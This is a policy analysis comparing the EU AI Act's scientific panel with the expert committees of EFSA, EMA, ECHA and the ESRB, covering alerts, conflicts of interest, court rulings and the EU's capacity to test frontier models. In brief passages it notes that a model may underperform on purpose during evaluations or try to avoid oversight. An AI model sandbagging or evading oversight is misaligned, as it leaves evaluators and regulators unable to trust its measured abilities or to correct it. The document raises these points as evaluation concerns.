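For decades, the EU has used outside scientists to assess risky products, mostly through specialised agencies. These include the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which also covers animal feed. Like the AI panel, their expert committees advise and the European Commission usually decides. But EU law often requires the Commission to wait for the committees' advice, and in many cases to explain any disagreement with it.

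The agencies are also separate from the Commission. Each has its own director, its own budget and several hundred permanent staff who prepare the committees' work. The AI panel has only a secretariat, which two parts of the Commission provide.

### An EFSA panel's scientific opinion

A company that wants to sell a new sweetener needs EU approval, and EFSA gets involved before the company applies. Under EFSA's founding law, the company must notify the agency of every study it commissions to support the application, including the laboratory and the planned dates. The laboratory must notify EFSA too. If the application relies on a study that nobody reported to EFSA, it is invalid unless the company has a good reason for the omission. The company can notify EFSA of the study and apply again, but EFSA then waits six months before checking whether the new application is valid.

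An application is also invalid if it leaves out a notified study without a good reason, so a company that ran five studies can't easily submit only the three with reassuring results.

EFSA's staff or a national scientific institute can do the preparatory work for an opinion, but one of the agency's 11 scientific panels adopts it. Each panel has at most 21 members. An opinion needs the support of a majority of them, and EFSA must publish any minority opinion alongside it. Commission officials may attend panel meetings but must not try to influence the discussion.

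EFSA also publishes the applicant's studies. The applicant can ask EFSA to withhold only a few kinds of information, such as details of the manufacturing process, and must show that disclosure could do significant harm. Even then, EFSA has to publish any conclusions about foreseeable health effects.

An EFSA opinion gives the Commission a scientific basis for its decision but does not bind it. EFSA's founding law has no general rule that the Commission must explain why it departs from an opinion, but some laws on particular products, such as genetically modified food, do require this.

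EFSA can also give opinions on its own initiative, and it has a duty that closely resembles the qualified alert. When it has information that leads it to "suspect an emerging serious risk", it must ask the member states, other EU agencies and the Commission for more information, and they must reply urgently. It then sends its evaluation to the European Parliament, the Commission and the member states. By contrast, members of the AI panel who suspect a risk can't ask for information until the Commission has appointed a rapporteur.

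EFSA's rules on membership are close to what Zenner wanted for the AI panel. The agency selects panel members for their expertise and considers geography only when candidates are equally qualified. EFSA's panels also choose their own chairs, whereas the Commission appoints the chair of the AI panel.

### The EMA committee's opinion on a new medicine

Some medicines, including those made with biotechnology, need an EU-wide authorisation before anyone can sell them in the EU. EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use assesses the applications. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out the procedure:

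1. The company submits a complete file, including the results of its clinical trials, and pays a fee.
2. The committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur, and it can add a co-rapporteur. They have at least 80 days to analyse the data, unless they finish sooner.
3. The committee can request more data, have an official laboratory test the product, or require an inspection of the factory, if necessary without warning.
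4. The committee adopts its opinion within 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. It aims for consensus. Otherwise, the opinion consists of the majority's position and any dissenting positions, with reasons for each.
5. A company that disagrees can request a re-examination, which a different rapporteur leads.
6. The Commission drafts a decision within 15 days of receiving the opinion. If the draft departs from the opinion, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation. Member states can comment before it takes the final decision.

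The company bears the burden of proof throughout. The Commission must refuse an authorisation if the company has not "properly or sufficiently demonstrated" the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy, and a refusal bans the medicine from sale across the EU. The reasons for every refusal are public.

This committee gives nationality even more weight than the AI panel does. Each member state appoints one member, and the committee can add up to five more for their expertise, so national appointees fill 27 of at most 32 seats. But these appointees represent their national medicines authorities and can draw on those authorities' scientists, so even a member from a small country may bring a team. Members of the AI panel serve in a personal capacity, so a national seat there brings one person's knowledge and perhaps some help from their university.

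The committee uses this procedure routinely. At one meeting in July 2026, it recommended 12 new medicines for approval and wider uses for another eight, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2026).

EMA's powers continue after a medicine goes on sale, and this stage is closer to the AI panel's situation. A separate EMA committee specialises in side effects. If concerns arise about an authorised medicine, the agency can require the company to carry out a safety study. If the company objects, the Commission confirms or withdraws the requirement. The AI panel has no comparable power.

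Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 will change parts of this system. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, but most of it will apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reports that the committee will have 180 days instead of 210, and that EMA will keep only two committees for human medicines.

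### The ECHA committee's opinion on restricting a chemical

Restrictions on chemicals are a better comparison for AI models, because the substance is usually already on the market. Companies that make or import a substance in quantity must normally register it with safety data, but they don't need the committee's approval first. If a government later thinks the substance is too dangerous, the government has to make the case for restricting it.

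A member state makes that case in a dossier, or ECHA does if the Commission asks it to. ECHA checks that the dossier meets the formal requirements and publishes it. Under reachonline.eu's *Article 70*, the Committee for Risk Assessment then has nine months to decide whether the restriction would be an appropriate way to reduce the risk to health or the environment. It must consider comments from companies and other interested parties. Like EMA's committee, it appoints one of its members as rapporteur and aims for consensus, but adopts the majority's position if it can't reach one.

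A second committee considers the costs and benefits to society. It has 12 months from the same starting date to give its opinion, according to *Restrictions process* (2007), and people have 60 days to comment on its draft. The agency must publish both opinions "without delay", according to reachonline.eu's *Article 72*.

The Commission then has three months to draft the restriction, so a draft could appear 15 months after ECHA publishes the dossier. ECHA can add up to 90 days if the risk committee disagrees significantly with the proposal. If the draft departs from the original proposal or doesn't take the opinions into account, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation, under *Article 73* of REACH (reachonline.eu).

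The European Environmental Bureau (EEB, 2023), a network of environmental groups, argued that the committees focus on risks they can calculate precisely and leave out those that are harder to quantify. Its example was a proposed restriction on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics. The committees calculated a risk very close to ECHA's threshold but left out exposure from people touching the material and then their mouths. EEB thought this exposure might have pushed the total over the threshold.

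### The European Systemic Risk Board

The closest existing model for issuing warnings is the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), since none of these three procedures is mainly meant for that. The EU set up the ESRB after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. It can issue warnings, which identify a significant risk, and recommendations, which also propose a response and set a timetable for it.

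The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) requires anyone who receives a recommendation to report what they have done about it and justify any inaction. The report goes to the board, the European Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the Commission. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council. The Commission can itself receive a recommendation about EU legislation.

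The duty to act or explain doesn't apply to ESRB warnings. A qualified alert is stronger in this respect, because the AI Office has to assess it and make a decision within two weeks. But the ESRB must send each warning, in confidence if necessary, to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the EU's financial supervisory authorities, while an alert might never go beyond the AI Office.

The ESRB can also issue general warnings. The six trading agents would be hard to cover with an alert, but the ESRB could warn that banks are relying on agents that behave too similarly.

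The ESRB needs fewer votes for a warning than the panel does for an alert. The board has 37 voting members, and 25 must be present. A simple majority of those present can adopt a confidential warning, so 13 votes could be enough. Adopting a recommendation or publishing a warning takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If the AI panel used the ESRB's rule for warnings, 40 members would have to take part, and an alert could pass with 21 votes instead of 31.

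The board can also get confidential data more easily than the panel can. If it wants information about individual banks, it must first consult the relevant EU supervisory authority, which can ask for more justification. Once the board has provided this, whoever holds the data must share it if they have legal access to it. The authority can therefore delay a request but not block it, whereas the AI Office can refuse the panel's requests.

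The ESRB is a much less useful model for the panel's membership. Most of its voting members are central bank governors, and the president of the European Central Bank chairs it. Its outside experts sit on an advisory committee and have three of the board's 37 votes, held by the committee's chair and two vice-chairs. A governor who supports a warning can often act on it in their own country, whereas members of the AI panel have no such authority and have to persuade others to act.

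### The committees compared

| | EFSA panel | EMA medicines committee | ECHA risk committee | ESRB | AI scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal duty to consult | When food law requires it, as for many approvals | Yes, for every EU-wide authorisation | Yes, for most restrictions | No; it mostly acts on its own initiative | No general duty |
| Burden of proof | Applicant, if a product needs approval | Applicant | Member state or ECHA | The board must identify a significant risk | The panel must give reasons for its suspicion |
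| Supporting staff | EFSA staff and national institutes | EMA staff and national authorities | ECHA staff | Own secretariat, with help from central banks and supervisors | Secretariat from the AI Office and Joint Research Centre |
| Effect of advice | Scientific basis for EU measures | Basis for authorising or refusing a medicine | Basis for the Commission's draft restriction | Recipients of recommendations must act or explain | The AI Office must assess an alert within two weeks |
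| Duty to give reasons for not following advice | Under some product laws | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail | For recommendations, not warnings | None specified for closing an alert |
| Publication | Opinions, minority opinions and most supporting studies | Assessment reports, and refusals with reasons | Opinions | Case by case, by a two-thirds vote | Opinions normally; unclear for alerts |

### Can AI oversight copy medicines?

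The AI panel differs most from EMA's medicines committee in what happens when the experts are unsure. A medicine whose safety the committee doubts normally stays off the market until the company provides better evidence, whereas a model whose safety the panel doubts stays on the market until someone finds enough evidence against it. A drug company also has a strong reason to answer questions quickly, since it loses sales with every week of delay, while an AI provider mainly wants to avoid a fine. Much of the committee's influence comes from medicines being kept off the market while doubts remain, and no improvement to the alert procedure would reproduce that.

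Drug trials also produce more reliable evidence than AI evaluations. If 40 of 1,000 patients given a new heart drug have heart attacks, compared with 60 of 1,000 given a placebo, statisticians have standard ways to judge whether the difference could be chance, and the pill sold later is the same as the pill in the trial. The result of a cyber evaluation depends on which tools the model can use, how the testers phrase the task and how long the model may reason. The model might also do badly on purpose, and the provider may retrain it a month later. A committee that had to approve models on this evidence could easily let a dangerous one through or hold back a harmless one.

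A medicine also has a defined use. EMA's committee can judge a cancer drug for patients with a particular cancer, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, some of which nobody has thought of yet.

These problems arguably make approval before release more important, because a recall comes too late for an open-weight model. That is a serious argument for stopping the release of a model with a known dangerous ability, but a less convincing one for making every provider prove that its model is safe, since nobody yet knows what would count as proof.

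The EU has good reasons not to copy the approval of medicines, but they don't explain why the AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons. Chemical restrictions also have no applicant and usually concern products already on sale, yet the Commission must explain any departure from the opinions of ECHA's committees. The ESRB deals with financial crises, which can't be tested in clinical trials, yet those who receive its recommendations must still respond.

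ECHA's committee spends nine months on an opinion, while an alert needs only a suspicion, so it seems right that the Commission should have to give the opinion a fuller answer. But that justifies a shorter explanation for an alert, perhaps a page, rather than none. Confidentiality isn't a good reason for silence either. The ESRB's system lets recipients explain themselves to other institutions without publishing anything, and the AI Office could explain itself to the panel and the AI Board in the same way.

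EFSA's rule on notifying studies may be the most useful to adapt. If AI providers had to register major safety evaluations before running them, the AI Office and the panel could see when a safety report left one out. The rule would have to exclude routine automated tests, which developers run constantly. It would also need a different penalty, since AI providers have no application that the EU could declare invalid. A fine is the obvious substitute, but it would probably require amending the Act.

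AI evaluations are new, which is also a reason to involve the panel more. EFSA is tasked with developing common methods for assessing risk, and the AI panel has a similar task. The panel should keep EEB's criticism in mind, because some dangers are much easier to score than others. If it relied too heavily on benchmarks, it might focus on how many software flaws a model can find and neglect whether the model tries to avoid oversight.

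The agencies' timetables would be hard to copy. In the 15 months before the Commission has to draft a chemical restriction, an AI company could replace the model that caused the concern, perhaps more than once. Even the new 180-day limit for medicines would be too slow for an urgent alert. But EMA's rules require its committees to have a procedure for adopting urgent opinions, which serves the same purpose as a 48-hour vote on alerts would.

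## How EFSA, EMA and ECHA handle conflicts of interest

A scientist with even a few shares in a food company can't sit on an EFSA panel, whereas the AI panel's independence test doesn't clearly exclude someone with €400,000 of shares in an AI company. EFSA, EMA and ECHA tightened their rules over about 15 years, under pressure from the European Parliament, auditors, campaigners and courts.

### The rules in force

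These are the main limits for ordinary members. Chairs and rapporteurs often face stricter ones.

| Tie | EFSA panels | EMA committees | ECHA risk committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current job in the industry | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Current shares | Excluded, whatever their value | Excluded, whatever their value | Excluded above €10,000 in one company or 5% of its votes |
| Former job in the industry | Excluded for two years | No part in matters about the former employer's products for three years | No part in decisions about the former employer for five years; excluded for two years if the job would cause repeated conflicts |
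| Research funding from companies | Excluded if private money exceeds 25% of the relevant research budget | May vote, but can't be rapporteur for the products of a company that funds their work through their institution | No vote on a company for five years after it provided over 25% of the research budget |

EFSA, EMA and ECHA all disregard shares in a broad investment fund that the expert doesn't control. ECHA's *Prevention and Management of potential Conflicts of Interest* (2026) explains that the agency tolerates small direct holdings because almost any manufacturer, from shoemakers to carmakers, uses chemicals, so a complete ban would not be feasible. AI regulation has a similar problem, since any company that offers a chatbot under its own name may be a provider. The AI panel's declaration form uses the same two figures, €10,000 and 5%, but only to decide which shares members must declare.

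For grants, EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) counts only funding for research on the panel's own subject. In its worked example, an expert has €1 million in research funding over two years, of which €200,000 is for work on that subject. The expert can't join the panel if €60,000 of that €200,000 is private money (30%), but can if only €40,000 is (20%). Because the other €800,000 is excluded, a large public grant for unrelated work can't lower the private share.

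The *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) is more lenient about grants to an expert's institution, but strict about future jobs. Members who intend to work for a drug company must tell EMA immediately, even before they sign a contract, and can no longer work for the agency after that. ECHA has a similar rule.

The agencies also check members' interests against each meeting's agenda. An EFSA panel member may advise a company on a subject outside the panel's mandate, but can't take part in any agenda item that overlaps with that advice. Members also can't take part in an item that reviews their own research. At ECHA, the committee's chair decides how far a member with a conflict may participate, and the member can ask the chair of the agency's management board to review the decision. EMA and ECHA publish these restrictions in their minutes, but the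 AI panel's rules don't require publication.

Specialists with a conflict can still contribute as witnesses. An EMA expert witness attends only the part of the meeting where the company is present, and the company can question them. The witness takes no part in the committee's deliberations. EFSA's "hearing experts" may present a topic and answer questions, but may not draft, discuss or vote on the opinion.

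EFSA can go further for its working groups, which prepare drafts for the panels. If an expert with a conflict is essential, nobody else is suitable and a hearing would not be enough, the director can let that expert join the discussion and drafting. Current industry employees and shareholders can't get this exemption.

EFSA checks a random sample of declarations of interest twice a year and can ask for an expert's tax declaration. It can ban someone for up to ten years for hiding a conflict.

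### What pushed the agencies to act

In 2011, after press reports of conflicts of interest at several agencies, the European Parliament asked the EU's auditors to investigate, according to its *Special report 15/2012 (2011 discharge)*. In May 2012, Parliament postponed its approval, known as discharge, of the 2010 accounts of EFSA, EMA and the European Environment Agency, partly because of conflicts of interest. Postponing discharge is a public rebuke, but it doesn't cut an agency's budget.

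The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (October 2012) examined EFSA, EMA, ECHA and the aviation safety agency, and concluded that none "adequately managed the conflict of interest situations", as quoted in FoodNavigator's *Best of a bad bunch* (2012). The auditors considered EFSA's and EMA's policies the most advanced of the four.

Some changes preceded the report. In April 2012, EMA introduced a procedure for dealing with breaches of trust by its experts. ECHA (2012) used the auditors' preliminary recommendations to draft a code of conduct, and proposed eligibility criteria for its scientific committees.

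EFSA resisted for longer. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment errors* (2017), the Parliament had demanded every year for four years that EFSA adopt a two-year cooling-off period, and EFSA's management had opposed it from the start. The campaign group counted 46% of EFSA's panel experts as having financial conflicts of interest, down from 59% in 2013. EFSA had pointed out that many of the experts it appointed in 2015 came from universities and research institutes, but the group doubted that this made them independent of industry.

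The count partly reflects a disagreement about how to define a conflict of interest. The campaigners wanted EFSA to consider ties to any company it regulates, while EFSA considered whether a tie overlapped with the work of the expert's own panel. A pesticide company's grant to someone on the animal welfare panel could therefore be a conflict under the campaigners' definition but not under EFSA's.

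EFSA adopted a new independence policy in June 2017. Its management board intervened to include research funding in the two-year cooling-off period, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017). The group welcomed this but still thought EFSA assessed interests too narrowly. In a 2021 review, EFSA described the reform as a response to the Parliament and civil society, and called its policy probably one of the most stringent among EU agencies.

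The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate was more about evidence than experts' finances. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. EFSA had relied partly on unpublished industry studies, which outside scientists could not check. The EU responded in 2019 with the rules that now require companies to notify EFSA of their studies and EFSA to publish them. Even a panel with no industry ties can lose public trust if it depends on company data that nobody else can see, and the AI panel may well face the same problem.

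### The university hospital case

Two court cases about EMA's experts show how far the duty of impartiality goes. The first concerned Aplidin, a drug for a bone marrow cancer. EMA's committee recommended refusing it, and the manufacturer, Pharma Mar, asked for a re-examination. Two of the experts EMA consulted worked for a university institute with links to a hospital. That hospital controlled a cell therapy centre that counted as a pharmaceutical company under EMA's rules. The Commission refused authorisation in July 2018. The General Court, the EU's lower court, treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company and annulled the refusal in 2020.

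The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023) overturned that ruling. Estonia had pointed out that Tartu University Hospital employed 4,656 people, of whom four made medicines. Excluding all the hospital's staff could leave EMA short of specialists, especially in rare diseases. The court held that only people who work for or with the commercial unit must be excluded. It sent the case back to the General Court without deciding whether the refusal was lawful.

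This supports the narrower reading of the AI panel's independence test, under which a university's own chatbot would not disqualify its whole staff.

### The rival drug case

The second case is more useful to AI companies. D & A Pharma wanted to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee gave a negative opinion in 2019 and again in 2020, after consulting a group of experts, and the Commission refused authorisation. One of those experts was leading an industry-sponsored trial of AD 04, another drug for alcohol dependence. A second was a consultant to two drug companies.

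The General Court saw no problem, because the company had not shown that either expert was biased and the group had reached its conclusions collectively. The court also reasoned that the two drugs were for different patients, since AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop.

The higher court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, rejected all of these arguments in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). It applied a test of objective impartiality, under which an EU body must offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about possible bias. The company didn't have to prove that an expert had said anything biased, which would have been almost impossible because the discussions were confidential. Making the decision collectively didn't remove the doubt, because any member, even one without a leading role, might have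 influenced the others.

The court also held that the General Court should have considered whether doctors might switch patients between the two drugs. If the drugs were rivals, the maker of AD 04 stood to gain from a refusal of Hopveus, so the person leading the AD 04 trial should not have been in the group, and leaving before the final vote would not have been enough. EMA has wide discretion over its independence rules, but it can't weaken them too far just to have more experts available.

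The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's refusal because of the conflict of interest and because EMA had convened a special group when its own guidelines called for its standing psychiatry group.

The ruling immediately affected another medicine, the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, which EMA's neurology advisers had discussed three days before the ruling. EMA annulled their advice because of possible conflicts of interest, which delayed the approval process, as Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) reported. EMA then revised its whole conflict-of-interest policy and cited both judgments as the reason.

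### Could an AI provider use this reasoning?

A provider could probably challenge a panel member's conflict of interest, but only by contesting a decision that relied on the panel. The right to impartial treatment comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and binds the Commission as well as its agencies. For example, the panel might send an alert about a model by exactly 31 votes, one of them cast by a member whose research project is paid for by a rival of the provider. If the Commission then designated the model as a systemic-risk model, the provider could argue, as the maker of AD 04 did, that the member's sponsor stood to benefit.

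The Commission's best reply would be that the alert only made it look at the model. EMA's experts had a potentially decisive influence on the refusal of Hopveus, because the Commission relied on EMA's opinion. If the AI Office based the designation on its own tests, the influence of the member with the conflict would be much weaker. The provider would have a good case if the designation largely repeated the alert, and a better one if that member had also been one of the three people who advised the Commission on what to do next.

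A larger majority would give the Commission only limited help. With 45 votes in favour, the member's vote would not have decided the outcome, but the member could still have influenced the discussion. The Commission could argue that one person has less influence among 60 than in a small expert group, but the court has not ruled on a body of that size, and many panel members may rely on the few who understand the evidence.

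The witness model therefore looks safer than merely abstaining for someone like Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face for METR. Wijk could present the findings, answer questions and leave before the panel discussed whether to send an alert about OpenAI. The case for this is weaker than in the Hopveus dispute because Wijk has no known tie to a rival of OpenAI, but EFSA's ban on reviewing one's own work would still require it.

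The Hopveus ruling also held that EU bodies generally have to follow the guidelines they publish. Once the panel's rules of procedure are public, a provider could also cite a breach of them, so the panel should not promise safeguards it can't deliver.

An AI company could win in court on procedural grounds without proving that its model was safe. The Commission could then repeat the procedure with different experts, but the model would stay on the market in the meantime, possibly without the extra safety duties. An AI company therefore has more to gain from such a win than a drug company does.

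### Who would the strictest rules exclude?

The table applies the strictest relevant agency rule to the types of AI expert discussed earlier, treating AI providers as the regulated industry.

| Expert | Strictest rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer who left an AI company in October 2024 and kept €400,000 of shares | EFSA and EMA: no current shares | Excluded until the engineer sells |
| The same engineer after selling | EFSA: two years' exclusion; ECHA: five years away from decisions about the former employer | Can join from October 2026, but can't work on the former employer until October 2029 |
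| Evaluator at a non-profit that relies on private donations | EFSA: no current job on the panel's subject outside public institutions | Excluded |
| Evaluator at a publicly funded research institute | EFSA: public-interest research is compatible | Admitted |
| Professor with €2 million from an AI company in a relevant research budget of €5 million | EFSA: private share above 25% | Excluded at 40%, and for two years after the funding ends |
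| Professor with the same €2 million in a budget of €10 million | EFSA: private share of 25% or less | Admitted at 20% |

Excluding the evaluator would hurt the panel most. EFSA counts a research institute as public only if it gets more than half its budget from public bodies. Unless their employers meet that condition, Wijk at METR, Mantas Mazeika at the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave at FAR.AI and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research would lose their seats. They could still appear as witnesses, but the panel would have fewer members able to question what witnesses told it.

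EFSA also treats lobbying groups much like industry, and its factsheet lists NGO employees among those it excludes (EFSA, 2024). A similar rule for the AI panel would address the complaint that some AI safety researchers have made up their minds about the risks, but a non-profit that both campaigns and does research would be hard to classify.

The 25% rule also produces odd results. A professor with €50,000 of company money in a €150,000 budget would have to leave, while a colleague with €2 million in a €10 million budget could stay. The percentage measures fairly well how much a researcher depends on private money, but it doesn't reflect the size of the grant.

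EFSA's rules are more lenient than the Commission's call for AI experts in one respect. A professor with a small contract to advise a crop-software firm could probably join the AI panel under an EFSA-style rule, because the advice doesn't concern the panel's main subject.

EFSA can also apply strict rules more easily because it has 11 panels with separate subjects. An expert with a conflict on pesticides may still be able to serve on another panel. The AI panel covers all general-purpose models, so an expert's tie to one large provider could overlap with most of the panel's work.

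### Fewer experts, safer decisions

Strict rules make recruitment harder. EFA (2025), a European patients' organisation, warned that EMA's new policy could exclude patient representatives who had advised drug companies on what patients need. There are already few such people. The drug industry's federation said strict interpretations could worsen "significant workforce challenges", according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. The industry clearly benefits from keeping its advisers eligible. However, legal commentary on Lexis+ also expected the Hopveus ruling to cause difficulties in rare diseases, where most of the few qualified experts work with companies.

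The agencies have kept working despite these restrictions. EMA's medicines committee was still routinely recommending new medicines in July 2026, more than a year after the stricter policy took effect. But EMA can draw on experts from national authorities and university hospitals across Europe. Far fewer public-sector experts evaluate frontier AI, so the same rules would probably make it harder for the AI panel to find eligible members.

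The gain in public trust is harder to measure, and campaigners kept criticising EFSA after its reform. The legal benefit is clearer, since conflicts of interest helped to overturn one decision based on EMA advice and delayed another. For the AI panel, barring members from holding more than €10,000 of shares in model providers would remove an obvious conflict with little loss of expertise. It would also be reasonable to have a cooling-off period that covers only the former employer and to let people with a conflict serve as witnesses. Copying EFSA's exclusion of privately funded non-profits would be a mistake while these organisations do so much of the independent testing of frontier models.

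## Whether the panel gives the EU its own technical capacity

Non-profits do much of the independent testing of frontier AI, partly because few governments have the people and equipment to do it. Through the panel, the EU has experts who understand this work, but they do not yet have the means to do it, since they have little time, no budget for experiments and no known access to unreleased models.

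Technical capacity consists of expertise, access to models and evidence, time and money, testing tools, and freedom to act on findings. A regulator that lacks one of these has to rely on someone else for it, often the company it is examining. The claim that the panel gives the EU its own capacity therefore depends on five premises:

- members know enough to judge frontier models;
- they can examine those models and the evidence about them;
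- they have the time and money to do so;
- they have suitable tests;
- they can act on what they find without anyone's permission.

The European Commission claims more modestly that these experts will "directly support" enforcement. That role leaves most of the work to the AI Office, so what the panel adds to the office's own staff also matters.

The premise about expertise is the best supported. Several members work for organisations that test frontier models, and Yoshua Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the AI Security Institute, the British government's research organisation for advanced AI. But the panel has only 60 people to cover eight fields, and the EU has access to their expertise only while they serve. When a member's term ends, the EU will lose what they learned about a company's models, unless the Commission renews the term or its staff have kept good records.

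Panel members are only partly free to act on their own. They can start an alert or write advice without permission, but only the Commission can require a provider to help investigate what they find.

### Sixty members, perhaps five full-time jobs

Panel membership is part-time, and the rules don't set a number of days. In its call for applicants, the European Commission asked for people who would attend meetings "systematically", prepare for them and comment on documents.

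In the panel's first six months, members had two regular meetings and a special one. If each took a full day plus a day of preparation, a member who attended all three spent six days on panel work, or 12 days a year at that rate. The table converts this rough estimate and two more generous assumptions into full-time jobs of 220 days a year.

| Time per member | Days a year for all 60 | Full-time jobs |
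| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 days a year | 720 | 3.3 |
| Two days a month | 1,440 | 6.5 |
| One day a week, 44 weeks a year | 2,640 | 12 |

Most members have demanding jobs elsewhere, so their combined work on the panel probably amounts to between three and seven full-time jobs. A few rapporteurs may do much more than the average member. Not all of this time goes to technical work. According to the European Commission, updates and planning took up the morning of the November meeting.

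The European Commission presumably expects to assign the panel more work than it did in 2026, because its Implementing Regulation ties the number of members to the expected workload and the Commission chose the legal maximum of 60.

### Unpaid alerts and expensive tests

Members earn fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so alerts they start themselves are unpaid.

If three members each spend 15 days drafting an alert and the other 57 each spend half a day reading it, the alert takes about 74 days of work. At €500 a day, the hypothetical rate used for the Maltese case, the three drafters would earn €22,500 in total if the AI Office had asked for the alert and appointed them to write it. They would earn nothing if they had started it themselves, so members have to use the panel's most independent power in their spare time.

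The AI Office could reduce this problem without a change in the law. The Act lists alerting among the panel's tasks, so the office could make a standing request for members to watch for risks in particular areas, and pay those who do. Members would still decide what to report.

Money for experiments is a bigger gap. The regulation covers fees and travel, but not the computing time to run thousands of tests on a model, so members have to pay for that from their own research budgets. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that letting an AI agent use more computation changes how capable it appears and how hard a task it can solve. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A panel member with a small grant could therefore test a model and miss an ability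 that a well-funded attacker would discover.

### About 40 safety staff at the AI Office

The AI Office's safety unit has far more working time than the panel. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to her reply, which Pisonero Hernández quotes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The panel can help most in other subjects, such as biological weapons and mass manipulation.

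Later figures differ. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit on 28 July. Three days later, McNeil reported that the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". Adding 38 people to the original 40 would have brought the unit to almost 80, but the New York Times still counted only about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The 38 were probably much the same people as the existing unit, so about 40 is the best current figure.

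Recruitment has been slow at times. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written when the office had just over 125 staff, reported that the office was struggling to hire a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The unit had still attracted some strong researchers, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's institute.

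The Joint Research Centre has had a smaller part. It shares the work of the panel's secretariat, and it organised the outside studies on the compute threshold. The Commission doesn't appear to have said how many of the centre's scientists work on frontier models, or to have given the centre a role in testing those models.

### Contractors build the tests

The Commission buys many of its testing tools from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender divided into six contracts. Five of them cover risks that panel members discussed in November, such as cyber attacks and loss of control. Under the European Commission's tender notice, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might happen and what level of risk should cause concern. They then develop evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", which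 is useful because a developer can train a model on public tests.

FAR.AI, which panel member Adam Gleave runs, leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, also in the group, had already won a US government contract for biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026). The Commission had hired all three by early February 2026, four months before it appointed the panel.

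Panel members could usefully review the contractors' tests, because the subjects overlap and a contractor has little reason to look for faults in its own benchmark. Gleave should leave any review of FAR.AI's work to others. The Commission would also have to let reviewers see tools it wants to keep private.

These contracts give the EU tests that no AI company controls. But FAR.AI and SecureBio are American organisations, and tests of frontier models go out of date quickly as the models improve. The Commission will keep the tools, though much of the knowledge needed to update them will stay with the contractors.

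### How the EU got access to Mythos

The EU negotiated its first access to the most dangerous cyber models. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited early access to about 40 vetted US companies and some government bodies, and later added British financial institutions. Commission officials met with the company four or five times and eventually flew to San Francisco to argue for access, The Next Web reported.

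OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to cooperate. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported OpenAI's offer of access at a time when Anthropic was declining to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

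On 1 June, the day the Commission appointed the panel, news came that Anthropic would give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model through an early-access programme. ENISA would be the first EU agency with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on terms and a secure way to use the model.

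The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a later order from the US Department of Commerce. By Anthropic's account, the order required it to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for anyone who was not a US national. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, about five months after the original announcement. It also had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released only a week earlier, and had previously received GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

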